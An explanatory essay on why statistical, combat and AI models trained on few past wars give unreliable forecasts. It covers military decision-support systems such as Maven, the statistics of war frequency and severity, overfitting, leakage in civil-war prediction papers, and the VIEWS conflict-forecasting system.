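# Why models trained on a few past wars can mislead commanders

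## Which models forecast war, and which decisions they inform

War forecasting means estimating in advance whether organised violence will break out, how it will unfold, and what losses and results a given plan will bring. Governments and armed forces have always done this by judgement, and for several decades they have also used models. A model is a set of equations or a computer program that takes in facts about a situation, such as troop numbers, recent clashes or satellite images, and produces an estimate or a recommendation. Its builders draw its patterns from past wars. There are few of these, they differ greatly from one another, and some were recorded far better than others.

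A common complaint is therefore that a commander who relies on such a model in a new war is relying on a summary of old ones. An equally common reply is that the commander's own judgement comes from the same few wars. The strength of each argument depends on the model and on the question the commander uses it to answer.

### What a commander wants to know

Some models forecast whether and where a war will start. Researchers call the start of a war where there was none before an *onset*. An onset forecast is usually a probability, such as a 4 per cent chance that a civil war will start in a certain country within a year. Generals are seldom the only users. A foreign ministry can use such a forecast to decide where to send mediators, an aid agency to decide where to store food, and a defence staff to decide which contingency plan needs work.

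When a war looks likely or has begun, people want to know how many casualties there will be, how much ground will change hands, and how many shells will be used each day and for how many months. The answers inform decisions about what to buy and how many units to send. These forecasts are weak on duration. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer at the US Department of Defense, acknowledged in September 2026 that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last.

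A commander choosing a plan has a narrower and harder question, which is whether the plan will achieve its aim. Staff officers usually draft several alternatives, which armies call *courses of action*, and the commander picks one. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, described by Richards and Arrington (2026) in *The Machine Staff*, an AI system drafted them in under a minute. A good forecast of the fighting does not settle the choice, since a force may win every engagement and still not get the political result it went to war for. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), retell Herodotus's story of Croesus, who asked an oracle in the sixth century BCE whether to attack the Persians. The oracle correctly told him that he would destroy a great empire, but this didn't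 help him judge his plan, because the empire he destroyed was his own.

Companies selling military software tend not to distinguish between these questions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists tasks that officials and vendors had proposed for AI. Its "prediction" category includes early warning of preparations for war, forecasts of combat outcomes, the probability that a course of action will succeed, and predictive maintenance, which means estimating when a machine part will fail. An air force can learn from thousands of similar parts wearing out, but it has far fewer similar invasions to learn from.

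A tool can also be used at the wrong level of command. Military writers distinguish the strategic level, where national leaders plan campaigns and major operations, from the operational level, where a commander coordinates several units, their supplies and their artillery targets. A model that a ministry uses to compare investments may rest on many assumptions that its expert users know. Probasco and colleagues warn against giving such a model to an operational headquarters that has hours to decide and nobody who knows the assumptions.

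### Three families of model

*Statistical conflict forecasts* estimate where, when or how severely organised violence will occur. In a typical design, a researcher builds a table in which each row is one country in one month or year. The columns record things like recent deaths in fighting, population, income and type of government, and the last column records whether violence followed. A fitting procedure finds the combination of the other columns that best matches the last one, and the researcher applies that combination to today's figures. The rows are the model's *training data*, the past cases from which its patterns or coefficients come. A property website estimates house prices in the same way from earlier sales, and if all those sales were of flats, it has no data on how much a garden adds to the price.

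*Combat models* compute losses, movement or victory from the forces on each side. Some are narrow and physical, covering the course of a dogfight, the right weapon for a target, or the way fragments fly from an exploding shell. Others, which analysts call campaign models, are meant to cover a whole theatre of war. They chain many smaller calculations together and fill the gaps with statistics from historical battles or with their builders' assumptions. Well-known examples are TACWAR, JICM and STORM. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models outside the purely physical kind have ever been adequately validated, meaning that their output was properly checked against reality. Armed forces use them anyway. The defence is that an unvalidated model can still help organise a decision and expose unquestioned assumptions, which is reasonable as long as nobody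 quotes its casualty figure as a prediction.

*Wargames* are often used together with combat models. In a wargame, people make the decisions for each side, and rules, umpires or a combat model settle the results. The game adds an opponent with ideas of their own. A single game is only one way that events might run, so it cannot give a probability, and few organisations can play the same game hundreds of times to estimate one.

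The newest family consists of *AI systems trained on simulations or on text*. In reinforcement learning, a program can run a simulated battle repeatedly and adjust itself towards whatever wins. NATO's science and technology office has assigned a research team to find out whether this method could support military decisions. The Pentagon has a related project, Ender's Foundry, which Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, described to a congressional subcommittee as a simulation environment for developing new tactics, drawing on data from live exercises. A *language model* is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. When asked whether an offensive will succeed, it composes an answer from patterns in what people have written about war and other subjects.

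Computers can simulate any number of battles to make up for the shortage of real wars, but people have to write the rules of the simulation. According to Probasco and colleagues, simulated data helps only as far as it represents reality accurately. Engineers can test a simulated missile, tank or ship against a real one, but they have no comparable test for a simulated government deciding whether to surrender.

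### Missiles, weather and people

A ballistic missile's path is easy to forecast once its engine stops, because it then depends on the missile's speed and direction, gravity and the air. A computer with a few good radar measurements can calculate roughly where the missile will land, without any record of earlier wars. Probasco and colleagues trust this kind of military prediction because it follows from well-understood physical laws and from data that bear directly on the case.

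Predicting what people will do in war can be compared to forecasting the weather. Weather obeys physical laws that scientists understand reasonably well, and observers have long recorded it with good instruments in the same atmosphere they want to forecast. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. War forecasters lack these advantages. Analysts can't measure intentions and must infer them from what people say and do, and no law of motion connects a general's opinion to an attack. The enemy also hides what it is doing and deliberately sends false signals. On this argument, anyone offering to predict an uprising or an invasion should give buyers much stronger evidence than someone offering to predict where a missile will land.

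Some human behaviour can be predicted. Supermarkets forecast demand well enough to keep their shelves full because their models use data from millions of purchases and shopping habits change slowly. War lacks both conditions, and losing the second alone can make a model fail. As COVID-19 spread in 2020, people changed their habits, and models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail. The new cases were *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they differed in kind from those in the training data.

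Differences in landscape, as well as human choices, can make a model fail. Probasco and colleagues point out that software trained to pick out flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes see such a failure on the screen, but often they cannot, because wrong answers appear in the same format as right ones.

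Even a good model leaves some uncertainty. Someone who tosses a fair coin many times can become almost certain that the chance of heads is one half, but still can't predict the next toss. Much the same is true of an enemy's next move, and the CSET report contrasts this with a Russian statement that looks forward to AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". It is reasonable to expect *calibration* from a model, meaning a match between the probabilities it gives and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

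Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gave the town's average yearly chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration also takes many forecasts to check. Researchers can score an onset model on every country in every month, which soon yields thousands of forecasts, though very few of those months contain the start of a war. A commander who hears that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of success will carry it out only once, and the result will be little evidence of whether the 80 per cent was accurate.

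### What is in service in late 2026

The systems that armed forces have adopted appear to predict less than their publicity suggests. Most are *decision support systems*, software that gives a commander information, predictions or options and leaves the decision to the commander, and they mostly supply information and options. Outsiders rely heavily on officials and vendors for the details. Probasco and colleagues say they had no exact information about the inner workings of the products they surveyed. The department renamed the Pentagon's AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, as Newsroom America reported in *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*. Experts have since called on the office to tell the public more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

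The best-known system is Maven, which began in 2017 as Project Maven. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and engineers built image-recognition software to alert them when an object of interest appeared. Today, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines sensor data, satellite images, intelligence on enemy troops and the positions of friendly ones on one screen. Aalok Mehta, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called it "essentially an overlay" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Once someone has spotted a threat, the software can turn it into a targeting task, compare the available aircraft and weapons, and lay out options for a strike.

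Use of Maven has grown quickly. US officials counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Stanley credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, which is a measure of pace. His account of Maven to Congress includes no estimate of how a war will end. In September he told the same conference that the department was not yet good at linking its supply data to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. A forecast of how the fighting will go would need that linked data.

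NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes a platform that connects the alliance's command systems and can run AI models from different suppliers. NATO's security board has cleared it for the alliance's classified network. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, staff used the system to automate the script of events and the opposing force's responses. These responses give the players something to react to, but a real enemy might not do the same.

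Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department says the network does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, listed "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. In its ordinary sense, that phrase means estimating where a target will be, or what will become one, over a short period. This is a much narrower forecast than a forecast of victory.

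Drafting options still involves prediction. Software that ranks three ways of striking a bridge must estimate each one's chance of success, its cost and its danger to people nearby. Parts of that estimate come from physics, such as range, fuel and blast. Other parts concern people, such as whether the defenders will have moved and whether losing the bridge will halt them or only inconvenience them. A commander sees a single ranking and cannot easily tell which parts went into it.

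GenAI.mil is the most widely used of these systems and the least specialised. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By September about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher count. A defence official told the news site Defense One that Gemini suits search and ChatGPT suits work with text. The ChatGPT version handles sensitive but unclassified documents, including planning and logistics papers, and officials intend to bring such models to the secret and top-secret networks.

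None of this is designed to forecast war, but a chatbot accepts any question a user types. Probasco and colleagues worry that its fluency makes it seem capable of everything, which leads people to use it for tasks nobody has tested it on. Half a million people use these models almost daily, and some of them have probably asked whether an adversary was about to attack or whether a draft plan would work.

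## How many past wars there are to learn from

Anyone who fits a model to past wars needs a list of them, and whoever compiles the list has to decide what counts as a war. Researchers most often use the list from the Correlates of War project, which includes a war between states if the fighting killed at least 1,000 combatants. The current version is 4.0, introduced in 2010 (*COW War Data, 1816–2007*), and it contains 95 interstate wars. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, calculated that a new one began every 1.91 years on average and that 79 per cent ended within two years.

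The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden has records from 1946 onward and uses a much lower threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the figures for 2025, lists 65 conflicts with a state on at least one side, more than in any earlier year. Thirteen of them were wars, which the program defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023.

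Even the figure of 95 depends on how war is defined. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, prefer Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Its threshold is 500 battlefield deaths, and the two sides need not be states. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Correlates of War compilers counted a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states at the time. Their list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China before 1884, which leaves out the Opium Wars. The test also excludes the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars.

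Researchers also disagree about the entries. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, applied the project's own rules to its 95 wars. In more than 30 per cent of them, they found something to correct in the basic facts: whether the war happened, who took part, who started it, or how it ended. Errors of the last kind matter for a model of victory because it learns from how past wars ended.

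### From 95 wars to none

Commanders usually need to know about a specific kind of war, which leaves fewer past cases to learn from. Suppose a staff wants to estimate how a war between two great powers would go if one had to attack across a sea against modern air defences. On the usual definitions, great powers have fought each other in about ten wars since 1816. These are the Crimean War, the wars of Italian and German unification in 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in the late 1930s, the two world wars, and Korea if China counts as a great power in 1950. None of them matches the staff's question, because guided anti-aircraft missiles first shaped an air war over North Vietnam in the 1960s.

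The staff can get some cases back by dropping a condition. If the two sides need not be great powers, the Falklands War of 1982 qualifies, since Britain landed troops on distant islands while both sides fired guided missiles. If the war need not involve guided missiles, the Pacific campaigns of the Second World War qualify. But each dropped condition adds cases that are less like the war in question, and the staff cannot tell from the data which differences are harmless. Someone has to judge whether the planned operation is more like the Falklands or Okinawa, and the model's output depends on that judgement.

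### Thousands of rows from a few wars

Modellers can make a dataset look larger by using one row for each country in each month, or for each battle, instead of one for each war. Monthly records on 170 countries over 35 years give 71,400 rows. By default, a statistical program treats these as 71,400 separate pieces of evidence.

Monthly records of whether a country is at war are not *independent*, which is the term statisticians use for cases where knowing the result of one gives no help in guessing another. A country at peace in March is nearly always at peace in April, for the same reasons. Similarly, a pollster who asks one voter the same question a thousand times has still polled only one person. Probasco and colleagues make a related point about uprisings. A system meant to predict uprisings can collect any number of social media posts and news reports, but the uprisings number in the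 hundreds at most.

A standard formula estimates how much the repetition reduces the information in the data. If each war contributes *m* rows, and the correlation between rows from the same war is *ρ* (0 for no similarity, 1 for identical rows), then *n* rows are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly death counts for 22 conflicts between states or fought by states abroad, a total of 119 conflict-years, or about 5.4 per conflict. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the 119 rows are worth about 37 independent ones. Daily records of the same 22 conflicts would produce tens of thousands of rows, but at that correlation they could never be worth more than 44 independent ones, a limit that only data from additional wars could raise.

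The same researchers found that in 44 per cent of cases a civil war's recorded deaths did not change from one year to the next. They think this is largely because when the compilers of the data had only a total for several years, they divided it evenly among those years. A five-year war with one known total then appears as five rows based on a single number.

Counting pairs of countries also inflates the evidence. Two hundred states make 19,900 pairs, and many studies treat each pair as a separate opportunity for war. Clauset objects that pairs do not go to war independently, because alliances and rivalries connect them. In 2025, for example, Israel was a party to three of the eight conflicts between states, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*, a yearly review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Israel was also fighting in Gaza and Lebanon, and these conflicts influenced one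 another. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) note in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* that the Battle of France and the attack on Pearl Harbor happened far apart, but historians put them in one war because the two events were connected.

Large tables from a single war can answer some questions. Ukrainian and Russian forces have flown enormous numbers of drones at each other, and an analyst can learn from the records how often a particular drone gets through a particular kind of jamming. Each flight is a fairly good case for that question, as long as both sides keep using the same equipment. But the whole table amounts to one case for predicting how two other armies would fight on other ground, since every flight involves the same two armies on the same front.

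### A few wars account for most of the deaths

War deaths are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme wars account for most of the total. In the Correlates of War data, the median interstate war killed 7,900 combatants, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. In the 1940s, after studying the sizes of wars, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, a relationship called a power law, and that wars start at random at a constant average rate.

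Clauset tested both ideas with modern methods on the 95 wars and could not reject either. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, with an estimated exponent α of 1.53, give or take 0.07. Among these larger wars, the chance of exceeding a given size therefore falls as *x*<sup>−0.53</sup>, so about 30 per cent as many wars exceed a size ten times larger, and about 9 per cent as many exceed one a hundred times larger. Clauset contrasts this with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

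An average calculated from a sample of such a population is unreliable because one extremely large value can raise it sharply. When α is below 2, as it is here, the theoretical average is infinite. But a war can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit to calculate a finite average. They worked with 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and scaled the deaths to today's population. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths on that scale, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths, and their corrected average was 36.9 million. The records understate the average because the worst war that could happen is probably not among them.

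Old death counts are often unreliable. For example, historians attribute about 13 million deaths to China's An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, partly because tax censuses counted fewer people afterward, but the counts may have fallen because the tax collectors had left. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis many times, varying the estimates and leaving out some conflicts. The tail of the distribution stayed about equally heavy, so their conclusion does not depend on any one doubtful number.

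A war's first year is also a poor guide to its final size. Clauset and colleagues divided each year's deaths by the previous year's and found that a tenfold or even a hundredfold rise was about as likely as an equally large fall. In the Guatemalan civil war, about 2,000 people died in most years, but deaths jumped to 10,000 a year in the early 1980s before returning to the earlier level. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. A planner who bases a casualty estimate on the typical past war is therefore likely to be roughly right most of the time but wrong by a factor of hundreds for the largest wars, which matter most.

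### Whether war has declined

A modeller must also decide how far back to go. If states now fight less often than they did in 1900, or for different reasons than they did then, wars from 1900 are poor training data, but leaving them out shrinks the sample again. Researchers have argued about this for decades, many of them using the same 95 wars.

In 1986, the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "long peace", because the superpowers had not fought each other directly on a large scale. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued more broadly that violence of nearly every kind has declined. He knew that war deaths have a heavy tail, and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely". He claimed that people's risk of dying in war had fallen, partly because of ideas and institutions.

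Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether chance could explain the long peace since 1945. The test used only the largest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these began between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, and repeated this many times to create alternative histories in which nothing had changed in 1945. About 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. By this calculation, the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could call it a trend. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war as large as the Second World War in any century is 43 per cent.

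Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar result from their longer record. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without one is weak evidence that they have become rarer. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested three meanings of "decline of war" for the book *Only the Dead* (2019), and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that only one of them showed a decline, and only at the end of the Cold War. Braumoeller found more variation between *international orders*, groups of states that share rules and leadership, such as the Concert of Europe after Napoleon. If that is right, modellers should perhaps treat each order as a separate population, and there have been very few orders.

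Other researchers do see a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied the same 95 wars but looked at the whole range of sizes instead of only the largest. Their best estimate for when the distribution changed was 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess, but the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

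Spagat and colleagues found stronger evidence of a decline in the Project Mars data. Wars began at a rate of about 1.34 a year between 1800 and 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did, and the probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. Much of this evidence depends on the violent nineteenth century, which the older list mostly omits. When they compared the post-1950 period with 1900–1950 alone, the probability rose to about 7 per cent. The evidence is also weaker for larger wars. The data contain three wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths before 1900, seven between 1900 and 1950, and four afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that even for wars above the median size, their method would miss a real 30 per cent slowdown more than half the time.

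The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. In a Nautilus interview, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset accepted that a person's chance of dying in war has fallen, but said the rate of wars of each size could still be steady because the world's population has grown. There is good evidence that there have been fewer wars of ordinary size since 1950, but there have been too few very large wars to tell whether their rate has changed. The fighting since 2022 has not changed this much. It has added one large war, between Russia and Ukraine, to which Uppsala University attributes at least 94,700 deaths in 2025. Most of the other conflicts behind the record totals are far smaller.

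### Eighty years without a great-power war

People often cite the eighty years since 1945 as evidence that great powers no longer fight each other. A simple calculation shows how much those years can prove. Suppose the chance of a great-power war is *p* in every year, independently of what happened before. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians take the highest *p* still reasonably compatible with the record to be the value at which a run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a value close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, which is called the *rule of three*.

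For eighty years the limit is 3/80, or almost 4 per cent a year, which would make the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years about one in three. The record is also compatible with a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which would make the ten-year chance about 1 per cent. No model can narrow this range by examining the eighty years more closely, because they contain no great-power war. It needs other kinds of evidence, such as the effect of nuclear weapons or the history of crises that stopped short of war, and people have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

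The rule also assumes that the risk stayed the same throughout. If the end of the Cold War changed it, only the 35 years since 1991 are relevant to the present risk, and the limit rises to nearly 9 per cent a year.

The count of zero great-power wars since 1945 is doubtful because the Korean War may have been one. Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and fought American troops for almost three years, while Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. The Correlates of War project lists China as a major power from 1950. If Korea counts, there has been one great-power war in eighty years. The best single estimate of the chance of such a war is then 1.25 per cent a year instead of zero, and the upper limit rises to about 6 per cent.

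An analyst who started counting in 1953 would find 73 years without a great-power war, which gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent on the chance of one in any year. But choosing that date because the last war ended then guarantees a count of zero, however dangerous the world is. Spagat and colleagues give a better reason for treating Korea as a boundary. They follow historians who argue that the war came close to the use of nuclear weapons and taught Washington, Moscow and Beijing to keep their rivalry limited. On that account, Korea was both a great-power war and a cause of the quiet that followed. This reading is plausible but rests on a single case.

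### More variables than wars

With few wars and many facts about each, a modeller can almost always find a rule that explains the past perfectly. Statisticians call it *overfitting* when a model learns accidents of its training data along with, or instead of, the real pattern. The table below shows four invented wars and a fifth that has not yet happened.

| War | Attacker controlled the air | Attacker had the larger army | Defender had no ally | Attacker won |
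|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | no | yes | no | no |
| Third | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fourth | no | no | yes | no |
| Fifth | yes | yes | no | ? |

One analyst concludes that the side that controls the air wins. Another concludes that an attacker wins when it has the larger army and the defender has no allies. Both rules fit all four past wars, but for the fifth, the first analyst predicts victory and the second predicts defeat.

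Other rules also fit the four wars. Three yes-or-no facts can combine in eight ways, and a complete rule assigns a win or a loss to each combination, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. The four wars cover only three of the combinations. A rule can assign either result to the other five, so 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 rules match all four wars. Sixteen of them predict that the attacker will win the fifth war, and sixteen predict that it will lose. On this evidence alone, a rule's perfect record is no guide to the attacker's chances.

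Real models use more wars but also many more variables. Ten yes-or-no facts combine in 1,024 ways, so at least 929 combinations have no precedent among the 95 interstate wars. Searching through many variables can also turn up false patterns. A meaningless yes-or-no variable has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the results of ten wars exactly, so someone who tries 700 of them has about an even chance of finding at least one match. Weighted sums, the most common kind of statistical model, have a similar problem. A weighted sum of nine variables and a constant can reproduce ten casualty figures exactly, even if the variables are random numbers.

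Modellers have two main ways to guard against this. One is to prefer simple rules, which in the table would favour control of the air. But that assumes war follows simple rules, and the defender's lack of an ally may have been what mattered. The other is to fit the model to some of the cases and test its predictions on the rest. This works well with thousands of independent cases. With ten wars, a modeller might set aside three for testing, and a rule that is no better than chance has a 1 in 8 chance of getting three yes-or-no results right. If the modeller tests 32 such rules, about four will pass. Simulated wars don't solve the problem, because people write the rules that govern them.

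Coincidence can also mislead a historian who has studied the four wars, but the historian has evidence that the table lacks. The historian can read the losing general's orders and find out whether the defence collapsed because its supply columns were bombed or because no ally came. Probasco and colleagues similarly argue that traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than an AI system where observations are scarce, because analysts can draw on a fuller understanding of each case. Knowing how one war was won can eliminate many of the 32 rules, but the next war may still be won differently.

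## How statistical conflict forecasts work and how accurate they have been

The usual list of interstate wars has only 95 entries, so researchers who want to test a forecast usually choose smaller outcomes that they can measure more often. For example, they forecast whether a country will become unstable within two years, or how many people will die in fighting in one country in one month. This gives them enough cases to score a model. Models have fairly consistently scored well at forecasting that a war will continue and poorly at forecasting that one will start or stop.

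### The first systems, and why some results collapsed

The US government paid for the first large systems. In 1994 the CIA began funding a group of academics later called the Political Instability Task Force (PITF). They listed civil wars, genocides and collapses of government since 1955, and compared each country that was about to suffer one with three stable countries from the same region and year. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues reported that a model using only four factors sorted more than 80 per cent of cases correctly two years ahead. The factors were the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Because onsets are rare, however, most of the countries the model would flag in a normal year stay calm.

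DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted faster forecasts for military headquarters. Its Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which began in 2007, used software to extract daily records of who had done what to whom from millions of news stories. A set of models combined these records with slower-changing facts, such as income, to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, ethnic violence and international crises in 29 countries of Asia and the Pacific. The number of threats and clashes in the news changes from month to month, while infant mortality barely does, so the builders could at least try to forecast when trouble would come as well as where.

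During the 2010s political scientists began replacing the older formulas with machine learning, and several reported large gains in accuracy. Two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, checked these results in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). *Leakage* means that a model gets information during training or testing that nobody would have when making a real forecast. It makes the model look more accurate in the paper than it is in real use.

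Kapoor and Narayanan examined twelve papers on predicting civil war whose data and code they could obtain. Four claimed that complex machine learning clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted variables and turns the sum into a probability. All four had leakage. In the earliest, from 2016, David Muchlinski and colleagues filled gaps in many countries' historical records with a statistical procedure that processed the training and test years together and used the column recording whether a war had started.

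Suppose the procedure fills in a missing export figure as 4 for countries where a war started and as 7 for the rest. A flexible model learns to predict war wherever the figure is 4, and it does very well on the test years because the same procedure filled their gaps too. A real forecaster can't fill gaps this way, since nobody yet knows where the next war will be. Two later papers, one by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood and one by Yu Wang, reused the same filled-in data. The last of the four papers, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, included variables that were close stand-ins for the outcome.

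After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression. In the Kaufman case, no model beat the *baseline*, a simple rule predicting that each country will stay as it was the year before. A model has to beat the baseline to be worth using. The remaining eight papers had not claimed a large advantage for complex models, so very little of the reported progress was left.

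The surest way to protect against leakage is to publish the forecast before the events happen. The team behind a system called VIEWS later organised a contest that worked this way, and Colaresi and Muchlinski both took part.

### How VIEWS makes a forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for up to three years ahead. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, the team lists the British, German and Canadian governments among the users, but says that for political reasons it rarely learns what they do with the forecasts. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (The Economist, May 2026) also lists the UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service, and reports that Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, has trained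 NATO officials on the system.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization is the only user whose plans are public in some detail. It is working with VIEWS on a fund that would pay out early when the risk of a food crisis rises, with a conflict index as part of the trigger. The fund had not started when PRIO reported on it. If it starts, forecasts will help trigger payments under a set rule, so the errors described below will matter more than when an analyst only views the forecasts on a dashboard.

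Staff at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) collect news reports of deadly clashes and record the place, the date, the parties and a best estimate of the dead. Their final figures take time, so VIEWS uses preliminary ones for recent months. Reporters do not reach every battlefield, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to establish how much violence goes unreported. The VIEWS team adds data on population, economy, political institutions, climate and geography to the record of violence. The version it gave to entrants in its contest had about a hundred of these added variables.

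VIEWS works at two levels. At the coarser level, each row of data is a country in one month, and coverage is global. At the finer level, each row is a square of half a degree on each side (about 55 kilometres near the equator) in one month, and Uppsala University lists only Africa and the Middle East as covered. This limit is partly technical. PRIO says that the database the team built in 2020 and 2021 has been extremely hard to maintain, and that extending the fine grid to the whole world would require extensive rewriting.

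The model tries to predict UCDP's count of deaths in *state-based* conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. This excludes gang wars and massacres of unarmed civilians. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a rival forecasting model, evidently uses a wider count, and it ranks Mexico sixth among the world's deadliest countries between August 2024 and July 2025, with 10,029 deaths. Most of those are killings among drug cartels, so anyone who reads a VIEWS map as a map of danger in general will greatly underestimate the danger in Mexico.

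VIEWS then runs many models and combines their forecasts into an *ensemble*, a kind of average. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) found that in an earlier contest, the combination of all entries forecast significantly better than the average entry.

Other forecasters predict different measures of violence. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit organisation that records political violence, runs the Conflict Alert System (CAST). According to ACLED (2025), CAST forecasts the number of violent events up to six months ahead, for countries and for regions within them. It separates battles, explosions and attacks on civilians, and for June 2025 it forecast 15,074 events worldwide. An event that kills two people counts the same as one that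 kills two hundred, so the CAST and VIEWS forecasts for a country can differ without either being wrong.

### From one number to a range of outcomes

Most conflict forecasts have been single numbers. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* gives an example from April 2026, when the International Organisation for Migration forecast that conflict, drought and flooding would force 304,362 people in Somalia to leave home within three months. A single number doesn't show how far off it might be, and it hides the risk of a war, which is what a planner most needs to know. A country with a 60 per cent chance of two deaths next month and a country with a 1 per cent chance of 120 deaths both have an average of 1.2 deaths, but only the second is at risk of a war.

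For this reason, the VIEWS team asked entrants in its 2023/24 contest for a *probability distribution*, a list of possible death tolls with a probability for each. Each team could represent this distribution with up to 1,000 simulated death tolls for every place and month. If 990 of them were large and ten were zero, that would mean the team considered war almost certain.

Mittermaier and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, built their entry for the fine grid in two stages. One model estimates the chance that a square will see any deaths in a given month. A second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many. If the chance of any deaths is 3 per cent, the program takes 30 of its 1,000 outcomes from the second model and fills the other 970 with zeros. The team trained a separate version for each month from three to fourteen months ahead, starting at three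 because recent data take a couple of months to arrive. For the first test year, the team had 4,378,740 rows of training data, and fewer than 0.4 per cent of them included any deaths.

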